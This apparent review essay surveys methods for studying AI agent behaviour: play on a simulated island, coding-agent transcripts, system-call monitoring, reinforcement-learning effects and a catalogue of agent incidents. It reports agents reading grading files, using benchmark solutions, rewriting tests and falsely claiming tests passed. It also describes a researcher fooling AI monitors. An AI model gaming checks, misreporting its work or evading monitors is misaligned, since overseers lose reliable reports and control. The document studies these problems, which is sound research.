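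### Applying an ethogram with a model judge

The researchers built their ethogram by watching replays and listing recurring activities. The list has 20 entries in five groups: building, climbing, patterns on the ground, sports, and techniques. For example, a tall tower is a single column of at least ten blocks, and bowling means rolling or throwing objects to knock things over.

They then gave the list to a model judge. To produce a timeline, the judge read each hour's transcript, divided it into consecutive spans of at least five minutes, and gave each one a single label. For this task the researchers added an "other" label to each group, which brought the list to 25, and separate labels for editing files, resting and service failures. To summarise a whole run, the judge read the agent's final memory files and marked which of the 20 activities the agent had recorded.

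The timeline works reasonably well for a time budget but poorly for counting events. An hour can contain at most twelve spans, and the judge merges anything shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring activity. If an agent spends three minutes bowling in the middle of an hour of drawing, the timeline records the whole hour as drawing.

The summary uses one-zero sampling, which Altmann advised against, and treats the whole run as one interval. It also relies on the agent's notes, so an agent that bowled but didn't write it down isn't recorded as having bowled.

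"Resting" is the hardest label to interpret. The judge had to use it when an agent deliberately paused, and pausing agents often answered each prompt to continue with a single full stop. Agent 9 did this after announcing that it was resting at the edge of its galaxy, a pattern of cubes it had just finished. An agent stuck in an idle loop might produce the same string of full stops. The judge has to rely on what the agent wrote to tell the two apart, so the label may reflect how agents describe their behaviour rather than a difference in the behaviour itself.

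Cloos and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's labels and a person's, and so no Cohen's kappa. The judge for these labels was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agents, so it could easily share their misreadings. One remedy would be to have two people label a random sample of hours, then compare their labels with each other's and with the judge's.

The researchers checked some labels against the world states. Eight agents had recorded climbing the Spire, and the replays confirmed all eight climbs. This kind of check works when a label has a physical definition, but it can't confirm that four blocks in a square are a memorial.

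### Thirteen runs from the same starting point

Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded that they combined a jump with a move to get onto platforms, and almost all discovered that throwing the rock produces cubes. Eight agents reached the Spire, three by stacking a column of blocks against it and five by using the rock as a step. The first arrived in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four agents built a tower at least ten blocks high.

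The runs differed much more in how the agents spent their time. Agent 9 used 31 cubes to spell its name. It later threw the ring into the sea by accident and built a heart in the ring's memory. When the ring came back, the agent used it as a basketball hoop. From hour 15 it mostly laid out patterns, including a sundial and several constellations. According to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026), agent 3 built a stone circle in the style of Stonehenge, then a tower that fell down. It arranged three of the fallen blocks into a piece it called "Hubris".

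Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. It spent most of its run drawing figures with the same twelve cubes and the ring, among them a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. It seems to have avoided climbing because of a claim in its notes, marked "verified", that jumping raises the body by about two centimetres. The other agents climbed by jumping, so perhaps agent 12 checked its height after it had landed. It later added a note advising itself not to waste time on climbing, and it read that advice at the start of every later session.

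All thirteen agents had the same weights, so they are more like one individual living thirteen lives. The island and the starting files were also identical, so the differences between agents must have begun with chance, mainly in how the model generates text. The memory files could then make a small early difference permanent. One could test this for agent 12 by continuing from its files at an early hour, both with and without the note about jumping. Cloos and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three other agents, but not on agent 12.

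### Other models and the limits of a fixed list

The researchers repeated the experiment with five agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and five running Kimi K2.6 in Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. Both groups recorded a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. Only one Codex agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The Codex agents spent more of their time editing files or resting.

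Each of these groups differs from the main one in both model and harness, so the results can't show which made the difference. The list of activities may also have exaggerated the gap, because it was drawn up from watching one group and so tends to describe that group best. For example, one Kimi agent repeatedly carried the ring or the rock across the island to set it on a summit, an activity that has no label of its own. The judge could, however, add unlisted activities when summarising a run. A second judge, which looked for episodes of play without using the list, found 112 in the five Kimi runs (about 22 per run), 75 in the five Codex runs (15 per run) and 495 in the thirteen Claude runs (about 38 per run).

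Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list limits how much diversity their measure can detect. They plot how many different labels each group of agents has accumulated over time, and these curves must level off as the labels run out, even if the agents keep inventing things. The list can also overstate diversity. A spiral and a letter count as two activities although both involve setting cubes on the ground, whereas Agent 12's butterfly and sailboat both count as "drawing". A measure based on the world states, such as how much the arrangements of objects differ from hour to hour, would not need the list, but it wouldn't distinguish a clock from a circle.

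### What the agents' own accounts are worth

By the end of their runs, the agents had written long files of techniques, many of them marked "verified". These files don't prove that the agents learned anything, because some entries were wrong.

Agent 10, for example, set out to juggle two blocks. Its program threw them both up, caught one and threw it again, then did the same with the other. After ten cycles without a drop, the agent recorded the problem as solved and built a monument to the achievement. Later in the hour it tried fifty cycles, and the program reported complete success in 2.4 seconds. But each throw should have kept a block in the air for about 2.6 seconds. The program had been grabbing each block within about 80 milliseconds of releasing it, while it was still in reach. The agent noticed the contradiction, added waiting time, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.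 It then logged a correction and rewrote its knowledge file.

This is impressive, but the false record remained uncorrected until the agent happened to try a longer test. Agent 12 never ran the test that would have corrected its note about jumping.

Other notes were partly right. Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher when thrown in mid-jump. Agent 1 measured a peak of 19.55 units for an upward throw while standing and 32.24 for one during a jump. It guessed that the block picks up some of the body's velocity, but the block might also go higher because it starts from higher up. To distinguish these explanations, the agent predicted that a throw made while falling would do worse. That throw peaked at 16.27, below the standing throw, which extra height at release couldn't explain.

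The researchers checked the explanation against the simulator's code, which sets the velocity of a thrown object as

$$\vec{v}_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat{d} + 6\hat{y} + 0.35\,\vec{v}_{\text{body}}.$$

Here $s$ is the chosen speed, up to a maximum of 10, $\hat{d}$ is the direction of the throw and $\hat{y}$ is the upward direction. A block thrown straight up at full speed leaves a standing agent at 16 units per second. It leaves at 19.5 if the body is rising at 10, and at 12.5 if the body is falling at 10. So agent 1 was right about the direction of the effect. Agent 9 had also recorded the discovery as verified, but wrote that a block takes on the body's full velocity, when it takes on only 35%.

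The researchers hadn't known about the effect. They had used Codex to write the island's code, and Codex had added the last term of the formula without being asked. They therefore couldn't have hinted at the technique in their instructions.

### Testing the agents on new goals

For a better test of learning, Cloos and colleagues compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen that had the same model and harness but empty memory files. Each agent got one hour on a fresh copy of the island for each of four goals.

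| Goal | After thirty hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
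| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | No tower shorter than 5 blocks |

The simulator determined the scores, so the agents' opinions of their own skill did not affect the results. The samples are small, and if experience made no difference, a gap as large as the 8 against 2 on the first goal would occur about 4% of the time. But the experienced agents did much better on three of the four goals.

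One agent with empty files discovered during its test hour that throwing the rock makes cubes, and then built five towers, so thirty hours of experience wasn't always necessary. An hour may also be long enough to learn how to stack a tall tower, which would explain why the two groups did about equally well at it.

### Editing the memory

The comparison shows that something in the files helped, but it doesn't identify what. To find out, the researchers chose three agents, erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's files, and compared the edited agent with the original. Both versions attempted each of the four goals five times.

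| Agent | Knowledge erased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock produces cubes | Number of five-block towers fell from six to two |
| 7 | Blocks don't stack reliably when placed, so throw them (false) | Tallest tower got taller |
| 1 | Throwing in mid-jump sends a block higher | First block onto the Spire took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds; more objects reached the Spire |

Agent 2's result is the most convincing. The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-block towers, so an agent that doesn't know how to make more should build two. The edited agent averaged exactly two, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change. Agent 7 improved, which rules out that any deletion harms performance. Agent 1 seems to have replaced a fast but unreliable method with carrying and placing, which was slower but worked better for moving many objects.

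Deleting an agent's note shows whether the note affects what the agent does. Reading the agent's account of its own learning can't show this, because a true note may have no effect and a false one may control the agent's behaviour, as with agent 7. Deleting a paragraph is also much easier than erasing one fact from the hidden state of a ForageWorld agent.

The statistics are adequate for the main results. With five runs of each version, the lowest p-value the test can give is 2/252, or about 0.008, and only when every run of one version beats every run of the other. Cloos and colleagues report four significant results from twelve comparisons (three agents on four goals), whereas chance alone would produce 0.6 on average at the 5% level. The unexpected improvement in agent 1's object count is the result that most needs repeating.

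The researchers chose these three agents deliberately, and all five runs test the same memory. A placebo test, in which they delete an irrelevant passage of the same length, would strengthen the design. So would adding the note about the rock to an empty memory file and checking whether the agent then builds more towers.

### Whether to call it play

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents played, citing four signs of play from research on animals and people. The agents made up unnecessary rules, such as hopping around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. They returned to old activities in new forms. They engaged in make-believe, as when one agent laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood on it as the hour hand. They also seemed to pursue goals for their own sake, changing or dropping them easily. The researchers do not claim that the agents enjoy any of this.

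The judge that searched for play had some sensible restrictions. Every episode had to include physical action in the world, with quoted evidence, and the instructions allowed the judge to find nothing. But the definitions were broad. Any new goal that an agent set for itself could count under the first signature, and agents on an island without tasks set all their own goals. Abandoning a goal counted under the last signature. In one of the catalogued episodes, an agent got stuck three times while carrying a block towards the Spire and put it down somewhere else. In another, an agent measured its walking speed again because its notes looked wrong. Both might be ordinary work rather than play.

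The judge also tended to repeat the agents' explanations as fact. Its summaries of one Kimi run describe a "broken body" whose jumps weaken with use, and a zone around the ring that stops all movement. These may be faults in the simulator, but the only special mechanic Cloos and colleagues describe is the rock that makes cubes.

In a separate comparison of three Claude models, a newer judge, Claude Opus 5, rated episodes from 0 to 100 on each signature. It read three runs at a time, in random order and without the models' names. Opus 4.7's total score was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Each total is the sum of the scores for all the episodes in a run, so ten mildly playful episodes can equal five very playful ones, and an agent that does more will tend to score higher. The average score per episode would help to separate how playful the agents were from how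 much they did.

It is hard to test in this setting whether an agent does something for its own sake. The island has no reward, hunger or task, and the hourly reset erases whatever the agent builds. Apart from adding to its notes, an agent could hardly do anything there as a means to something else. A more informative experiment would offer the agent a useful job on the same island and record how often it went back to its games.

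#### The instruction to be curious

Clawblox's project page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal", but the researchers supplied that disposition. They gave the agents a file called SOUL.md, which said that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. Co-author Daniela Rus regards play as behaviour that seeks novelty and satisfies curiosity, according to 24 Канал's *ШІ лишили на віртуальному острові без завдань і правил*. If she is right, telling an agent to be curious comes close to telling it to play.

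In reply, the researchers ran five more Claude agents without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. So the range probably doesn't depend on those particular sentences. But they compared the runs using the one-zero summary of the agents' notes, which would miss a large change in how much time the agents spent on each activity. Their catalogue of play episodes also leaves out these five runs, so the result applies to activities in general rather than to play.

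Some of the prompting also remained. The program still prompted these agents to continue doing whatever they wanted, and they still had the template for the knowledge file, which includes a category for hypotheses and an instruction to note what would confirm or refute each one. Cloos and colleagues credit the agents with a scientific attitude. Further runs could test how much of it remains when the agents start with a blank file.

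#### What the model has read

Claude's training text includes descriptions of basketball, Stonehenge and people stranded on islands, so an agent could be acting out a familiar story about a curious castaway. Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agents were in a world that didn't exist when the model was trained, and what they learned there improved their later performance.

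The physical facts that the agents learned were new, but sceptics need only argue that the idea of bowling or building a memorial could have come from text. An agent playing the role of a castaway would also learn new facts about the island. Changing the story would be a better test. The researchers could replace names such as "Spire" and "Ring" with numbers, or describe the agent as a patient caretaker, and see which activities continue.

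In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos also argues that the agents' improvement on later goals is causal evidence that their behaviour shares some underlying mechanisms with human and animal play. The improvement shows that experience on the island was useful, but people also learn from drills, jobs and instruction manuals, so learning alone doesn't distinguish play from other ways of learning. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports a similar doubt from a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour.

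A third group of agents would test Cloos's argument. They would spend the same thirty hours on the island working through assigned exercises, then attempt the same four goals. If they did as well as the agents that had chosen their own activities, the benefit would come from time on the island rather than from anything specific to play.

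## Coding agents at work: transcripts, system records and training effects

Unlike the agents on the island, coding agents usually have a job, such as fixing a bug, and developers usually judge them by running tests on the result. A researcher can read an agent's transcript to find out how it reached that result, but one run may contain dozens of commands and many pages of text. Comparing hundreds of runs means turning them into counts, categories or scores. Transcripts also contain only what the agent wrote, the commands it issued and the output it received, not everything those commands did to the computer.

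### Five views of a transcript

In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) built a coding agent called Ada that can read code but not edit it. Ada has tools for outlining a file, reading a range of lines and finding where a name is defined or used. It can also write notes, ask the researchers for help and record a conclusion. At each turn it gives a short reason and uses exactly one tool. A run ends when Ada declares its conclusion final or reaches 100 turns. Ada has no test to check whether it has finished, so within that limit it has to judge for itself when to stop.

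The researchers ran Ada once on every combination of six real codebases, four kinds of task (such as describing a program's architecture or tracing how a feature works), four language models and four instruction conditions. Ada received the standard prompt, a budget of 12 turns, an instruction to treat prior familiarity with the code as weak intuition and rely on evidence, or both the budget and the evidence instruction. This made 384 runs, and another 24 with a coach brought the total to 408.

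Zhuo and Liu analyse the transcripts through five "lenses", each of which reduces a run to a different kind of data.

| Lens | What it measures | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface activity | Turns, time, files and lines viewed | All four models did less with a turn budget |
| Journey arc | The order and timing of tool calls | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had compact runs; DeepSeek-V3.2 spent longer on outlines |
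| Action policy | Pairs of consecutive tool calls | GPT-4o read adjoining lines; Qwen3.5 skimmed across files |
| Adjudication | Model judges' scores for conclusions and for how Ada reached them | Relevance to the task ran from 0.17 (GPT-4o) to 0.87 (Qwen3.5) |
| Codebase footprint | Which files and lines Ada viewed | Architecture tasks led to wide coverage, tracing a feature to narrow coverage |

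Outlining a file and reading lines account for 80.1% of all tool calls, so counting tools hardly distinguishes the models. The action policy lens is useful because it uses the order of calls, which does distinguish them. If Ada reads lines 1 to 50 and then 51 to 100 of the same file, the lens labels the pair a "close read". It labels a jump to another file a "skim". These labels follow fixed rules, so no observer has to decide what Ada was trying to do. But the lens reports them as shares of all transitions, which can mislead. Every completed run has one ending, which makes up 10% of the transitions in a run of 10 but only 2.5% in a run of 40. Zhuo and Liu therefore warn against reading the larger share of endings under a turn budget as a change in behaviour.

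GPT-4o's results show why an agent's navigation isn't enough to judge its work. It read closely, which on its own would have suggested careful work. The judges scored its conclusions at 0.845 for resting on evidence from the code, but at only 0.174 for relevance to the task.

That result also undermines one of the study's main conclusions, that different models take different routes but "arrive at comparable understanding". Changing the model made a very large difference to average relevance, which stayed between 0.608 and 0.632 when only the instructions changed. Zhuo and Liu also describe different routes in runs with the same configuration, but the grid has only one run per combination, so it can't show how much two identical runs would differ. The averages for each model and set of instructions are more reliable, because each covers 24 runs on the same codebases and tasks.

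The instruction to rely on evidence barely changed where Ada looked, and the judges' score for how far its notes and conclusions rested on the code fell slightly. Zhuo and Liu suggest that Ada adjusted its written claims more than its search for evidence, which they compare to meeting the letter of an instruction without its purpose. But the instruction should have raised the judges' score, so it seems safer to conclude that the instruction had little effect.

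Timing is also easy to misread. With a turn budget, GPT-4.1's average time per turn rose from about 5 seconds to more than 15. Zhuo and Liu decline to attribute the pauses to the agent. Harder thinking could explain them, but so could a busy server, and the correlation between time per turn and output length was only 0.397.

In the coached runs, all with GPT-4.1, a panel of model judges read the run so far, and a coach could send a hint or reject a conclusion. Ada took 2.5 times as many turns and visited 3.4 times as many files, but its conclusions got worse. Their median score for being grounded in the code fell to about 0.68, from a usual range of 0.85 to 0.95. Ada spent much of the extra time on repeated attempts to conclude, partly because the set-up requires a rejected agent to try again. Zhuo and Liu interpret the result as a limit on how far outside feedback can steer an agent, but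 the runs show only that this coach didn't help this model. Testing a coach that could give hints but not reject conclusions would show whether the rejections made the conclusions worse.

### A shared list of actions

Ada's transition labels depend on its tools, so they can't describe another agent. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general ethogram called Act-ONOMY, with 10 actions divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. "Grounding" means exchanging information with users, tools, other agents or the surroundings, and "retrieval" means looking something up. "Reasoning", "planning", "evaluating" and "deciding" are kinds of deliberation, while "executing" means carrying out a step or submitting an answer. "Reflecting" means examining one's own earlier steps, "learning" means changes that last beyond the episode, and "memory" means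 storing, updating and discarding notes.

The researchers developed the Act-ONOMY list from 565 sentences in 20 papers about agents, guided by an existing theory of how language agents work. The list is therefore based on how researchers describe their agents, whereas an observer of animals would normally start by watching the animals. Many of its categories are purposes or mental operations rather than movements, so a label such as "reflecting" means that the agent wrote something that reads like reflection.

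A language model applies the list by going through a transcript turn by turn and labelling each passage that indicates a behaviour. Gao and colleagues used this method to profile three agents from 100 runs each. AG2, a framework in which several agents talk to each other, solved mathematical word problems. HyperAgent and SWE-agent tried to resolve issues (bug reports and feature requests) in public software projects.

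| Share of labels | AG2 | HyperAgent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 20.3% | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| Grounding | 18.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Reflecting | 0.8% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

AG2 also had the largest share of evaluating, at 13.6%. HyperAgent devoted 24.0% of its labels to reasoning and SWE-agent 15.7%.

Each profile reflects both the agent and its tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that AG2's evaluating may come from the mathematics and from instructions to verify answers. Even the two software agents aren't directly comparable, because none of the 100 HyperAgent tasks appears on the list of issues that HyperAgent resolved. Its profile apparently describes only failures, which could partly explain any difference from SWE-agent. All three agents would need to attempt the same issues to separate these causes.

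Gao and colleagues did check whether the profiles are stable. They measured the gap between two profiles, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each profile with the average of the two, $M$:

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P_a \log\frac{P_a}{M_a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q_a \log\frac{Q_a}{M_a}}$$

Here $P_a$ is the share of action $a$ in profile $P$, and identical profiles have a distance of 0. The researchers repeatedly drew separate groups of 25 runs. Two groups from the same agent had a median distance of 0.060 to 0.069, compared with 0.149 to 0.244 for groups from different agents. So 25 runs are enough for a repeatable profile of an agent on a given pool of tasks. The ranking of actions by frequency also changed little across the three models used for labelling.

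Agreement on individual labels is less reassuring. The table gives kappa values, and the top row uses a version of kappa for more than two observers. Each of the three rows comes from a different sample of text.

| Who labelled | 10 actions | 46 sub-actions | 120 detailed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Two people | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A person and one model | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |

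In the most detailed categories, the models agreed with each other far more than two people did, but hardly agreed with a person. The models may apply a long codebook more consistently or share the same reading habits. Their agreement figures also cover only passages that all three had picked out, so they leave out disagreements about whether there was anything to label.

The most interesting candidate for a failure pattern in Gao and colleagues' study came from an unresolved run in which SWE-agent noted that it would be prudent to test its change but that it couldn't run the necessary server, then submitted anyway. Gao and colleagues then examined 32 runs and found that an agent recognised such a limit and submitted regardless in 4 of 16 unresolved runs and 1 of 16 resolved ones. If the pattern were unrelated to success, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about a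 third of the time. The finding also depends on the detailed labels, on which people agree least, and Gao and colleagues say that diagnosing failures from these labels needs further validation.

### One run, two records

Better labels can't recover information that is missing from a transcript. When an agent runs a script, the transcript records only the command and whatever the script prints. To open a file, start another program or connect to another computer, the script has to send a request, known as a system call, to the operating system. A monitor outside the agent can log these calls.

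In this invented run, a coding agent has to fix a bug that swaps days and months.

| Step | Transcript | Label from the transcript | System record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches the project for "parse_date"; the output is one line from `dates.py` | Retrieval | The search program opens 41 files, including the tests |
| 2 | The agent writes that day and month are in the wrong order, and edits `dates.py` | Reasoning, executing | An editing program writes to `dates.py` |
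| 3 | The agent writes that it will verify the fix, and runs `check.sh`, which prints "done" | Evaluating | The script contacts a package server and rewrites `settings.txt`; no test program starts |
| 4 | The agent reports that the tests pass and that it changed only `dates.py` | Executing | Nothing |

The two records differ most clearly at step 3. "Evaluating" is a fair label for what the agent wrote, but the script only updated some settings, so no evaluation took place. Both claims in the final report are therefore false. The agent may have misread "done", and neither record shows that it intended to mislead.

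The system record would be the misleading source at step 1, where the search program opened the tests, found nothing and returned none of their contents to the model. A researcher who saw only that record might conclude that the agent had read the tests before writing its fix. The transcript would correct this mistake because it contains the output the model received. It also contains the diagnosis at step 2, whereas the system record shows only that a file changed.

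### Commands, files and hosts

AgentSpy (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs a coding agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that starts each run in the same state, and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. It leaves out frequent calls that don't identify a file, a program or another computer on the network, such as requests for memory.

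The software reduces each log to a star-shaped graph. The centre represents the whole run, and a line with a count connects it to each command, file and host that the agent or its programs used. For the invented run, one line would lead to the search program and another to the package server, each with a count of 1. The graph omits the order of events and which program did what, but runs are easy to compare because a file keeps the same name from one run to the next.

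In one real task, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. Its transcript shows one piece of code that looks up titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The system record shows 35 connections to Crossref for seven titles. Later the agent ran a script to search Google Scholar. The script lacked software it needed, and the system record shows that it never contacted any host. The agent still passed all nine tests.

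To measure how similar two runs are, Bühler and colleagues convert the counts into proportions within each type of resource. If $p_a(r)$ is the proportion for resource $r$ in run $a$, then

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_r \min\big(p_a(r), p_b(r)\big)}{\sum_r \max\big(p_a(r), p_b(r)\big)}.$$

Suppose one run makes three-quarters of its connections to host X and a quarter to host Y, and another splits its connections equally between the two. Taking the smaller proportion for each host gives 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, and taking the larger gives 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, so the similarity is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. The overall score averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

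The researchers tested the measure on 77 tasks, with three models and three runs of each task. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of three runs of one task were more similar than sets that included runs of another task. The test was easy because the researchers paired each task with the one whose written guidance differed most, and different tasks come with different files. File names alone separated the tasks about as well on average as all three types of resource together, though less reliably from task to task. The result is therefore evidence that the measure can tell tasks apart, but not of how well it distinguishes two strategies for the same task, which is what someone studying behaviour would usually want to know.

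Bühler and colleagues addressed that more directly by manually inspecting the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test, 264 runs in total. Two of the researchers independently read the reports and flagged a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour. The subcategories can overlap.

| Behaviour | Combinations flagged, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 (18.2%) |
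| – Contacted a service that the task didn't call for | 8 |
| – Read the test files used for grading | 6 |
| – Explored the surrounding system | 5 |
| Reached the result without the developers' guidance | 15 (17.0%) |
| – Ignored some or all of the guidance files | 14 |
| – Used the benchmark's own solution | 2 |

The models read the grading files in six of the 88 combinations (7%), but all six cases involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its rate was 22% (6 of 27), while the other two models had no cases in 61 combinations, so the overall rate is not representative of any of the three.

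These are also one-zero scores, in which a combination is flagged if the behaviour appears in any of its three runs. The 16 flagged combinations could therefore represent as few as 16 of the 264 runs, or 6%. Restricting the sample to combinations that passed everything may also raise the figure, because an agent that has seen the tests is more likely to pass them. The sample can show that passing results can hide such behaviour, but it is not suitable for estimating how common the behaviour is in general.

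The two inspectors agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.96 and 0.92), but what counts as "unrelated" is still open to question. In one flagged run, on the bibliography task, the agent searched the web with DuckDuckGo. The task hadn't called for a search, but the agent was trying to check whether the references existed, so "unrequested" would be a better word. When an agent's purpose was unclear, the inspectors checked its transcript.

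### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Neither kind of record can show where a habit came from. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) could compare copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning because they trained it themselves, in an open project called OpenThoughts-Agent. They started with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and trained it on examples of a stronger model's work. They then applied reinforcement learning on short programming problems, rewarding the agent only when its solution passed all the tests.

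Both copies then attempted the same held-out tasks. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. The transcripts also changed. The last column of the table divides each count by the number of tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) the agent wrote.

| Average per run | Before | After | Change | Change per token written |
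|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written by the agent | 4,254 | 6,499 | +53% | – |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 | +31% | −14% |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 | +48% | −3% |
| Self-correcting phrases | 0.63 | 1.14 | +81% | +18% |
| Tokens in marked "thinking" passages | 30.3 | 65.4 | +116% | +41% |

Raoof and colleagues emphasise that the agent explores more and that its reasoning "expands sharply". But the runs also got longer, and adjusting for length removes most of the rise in self-correction. Thinking more than doubled, but only to about 65 of the roughly 6,500 tokens in a run, so the increase is unlikely to explain much of the improvement by itself.

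The researchers' description of the change also seems to contradict these figures. In the main text, they say reinforcement learning replaced loops of thinking and exploratory commands with a "compact" routine of exploring, patching and submitting, but in the appendix they report more exploration. Each description may be true of different tasks. In eight of 30 pairs of transcripts, each pair from the same task, a model judge tagged the later transcript as shorter or as having fewer tool calls. An average can't show such a split, so it would help to plot the change in length for each task, separating tasks the earlier copy had already solved from those it hadn't.

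The comparison keeps the base model, the earlier training and the test tasks the same, so the differences can reasonably be attributed to this final stage. Attributing them to reinforcement learning in general would go too far, because the results depended heavily on the practice problems. Raoof and colleagues ran the same procedure from the same starting copy with eight different sources of problems. The starting copy averaged 15.1% across three benchmarks. After training, the averages ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, and five of the eight were within about one point of the starting average. The design also does not show whether the differences came from learning from reward or simply from more training on these problems. To separate the two, another copy would have to train on worked solutions to the same problems for as long.

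The detailed figures also come from the best of the eight runs. Three near-repeats of that run, with slightly different settings, averaged between 19.7% and 21.7%, so the score is fairly repeatable. But the Atari agents showed that agents with similar scores can have different habits, so the behavioural counts need the same check across repeats.

Raoof and colleagues argue that the agent became more capable and did not learn to exploit the reward scheme. Some of their reasons are weak. They consider a rise in the share of calls declaring a task complete, from 1.9% to 3.0%, inconsistent with learning to stop early, but a higher share is hardly evidence against early stopping. The longer runs are better evidence. The strongest evidence is that 18 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks went from failure to success and only one went from success to failure, on issues quite unlike the short problems used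 in training.

The scores and counts of tool calls still would not reveal a script that opened the grading files. Running both copies several times on each task under a monitor like AgentSpy would show whether reinforcement learning had changed how often scripts open those files.

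## Collecting misbehaviour from real use and testing its causes

Bühler and colleagues inspected runs on tasks they had chosen in advance and found agents reading the grading files. People who use models for real work also run into misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. These cases are realistic, but each is a single anecdote that doesn't show how often the behaviour happens or what triggers it. In 2026, some researchers proposed turning such cases into experiments, an approach they call model ethology. They want to know whether a model is aligned in the average case, meaning that it usually does the work people give it as they intended.

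*Large Language Model Ethology*, a 2023 series of posts, had already proposed studying language models the way ethologists study animals. Its author wanted to draw attention to the approach rather than build rigorous foundations, and left about 80% of the series unposted. The 2026 proposal is more specific about procedure.

### Saving the moment before

The procedure starts with a database of misbehaviour. If a coding agent rewrites a test instead of fixing the bug, for example, researchers would save the task and the state of the environment just before the rewrite. Unlike an ordinary ethogram, the database would contain actual cases that researchers can replay.

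A saved state makes rare behaviour easier to study. Suppose an agent rewrites tests in one of every 1,000 runs from the start of a task, but in a third of runs that continue from the saved state. A researcher could then observe the behaviour dozens of times in an afternoon. But the original misbehaviour may have been a fluke, so researchers first need to rerun the agent from the saved state without changing anything, as Canale and Soulis did with their placebo runs.

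Researchers can then vary the environment while keeping the model fixed. Biologists similarly play recorded alarm calls with no predator around to find out how animals respond to the call alone. If the coding agent had failed the tests four times and nobody seemed to be checking its work, a researcher could remove the failures in some runs and add a human reviewer in others. The researcher could also ask the agent to summarise its work or write a handover note, to see whether it mentions the rewritten test.

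Because the weights stay the same, any effect the researcher finds occurs in the model people actually use. The researcher must argue that the altered situation still resembles real use. A simulated company server may return answers that no real server would, or may reveal to the model that it is in a test. Using the saved state to test a newer model adds another problem, because the old model took the earlier steps and the new one might never have reached that point.

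Alternatively, researchers can keep the environment fixed and change the model. They can fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour, or steer it by adding to its internal activity, as Jucys and colleagues did to make VPT punch. This produces a model organism, a version that misbehaves often enough to study. Researchers then need to argue that the modified model misbehaves for the same reasons as the original, because fine-tuning might create a new behaviour that looks the same but has different triggers.

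This is difficult to check directly because the behaviour is so rare in the original model. Suppose fine-tuning raises its rate from 0.1% to 30%, and adding a reviewer halves that to 15%. About 120 runs with the reviewer and 120 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting the same halving in the original model, from 0.1% to 0.05%, would take about 47,000 runs of each kind. Researchers can probably check only a few of the most important predictions in the original model, ideally starting from saved states where the behaviour is more common.

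### What gets into a catalogue

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). In 25 of the cases, the agent did both to some extent.

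The catalogue doesn't establish that agents that overreach are deceptive more than half the time, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed, considered worth reporting and described in enough published detail for METR to score. Deceptive cases may be overrepresented because they make better stories, or underrepresented because successful deception goes unnoticed. Undetected deception is plausible. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher acting in place of an AI model disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

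*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends learning from aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems cover near-misses as well as accidents. If a catalogue of agent incidents included near-misses, its contents would depend less on which incidents caused harm or attracted publicity. It still wouldn't give an incident rate, because nobody would know how many uneventful runs there had been.

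### From cases to rates

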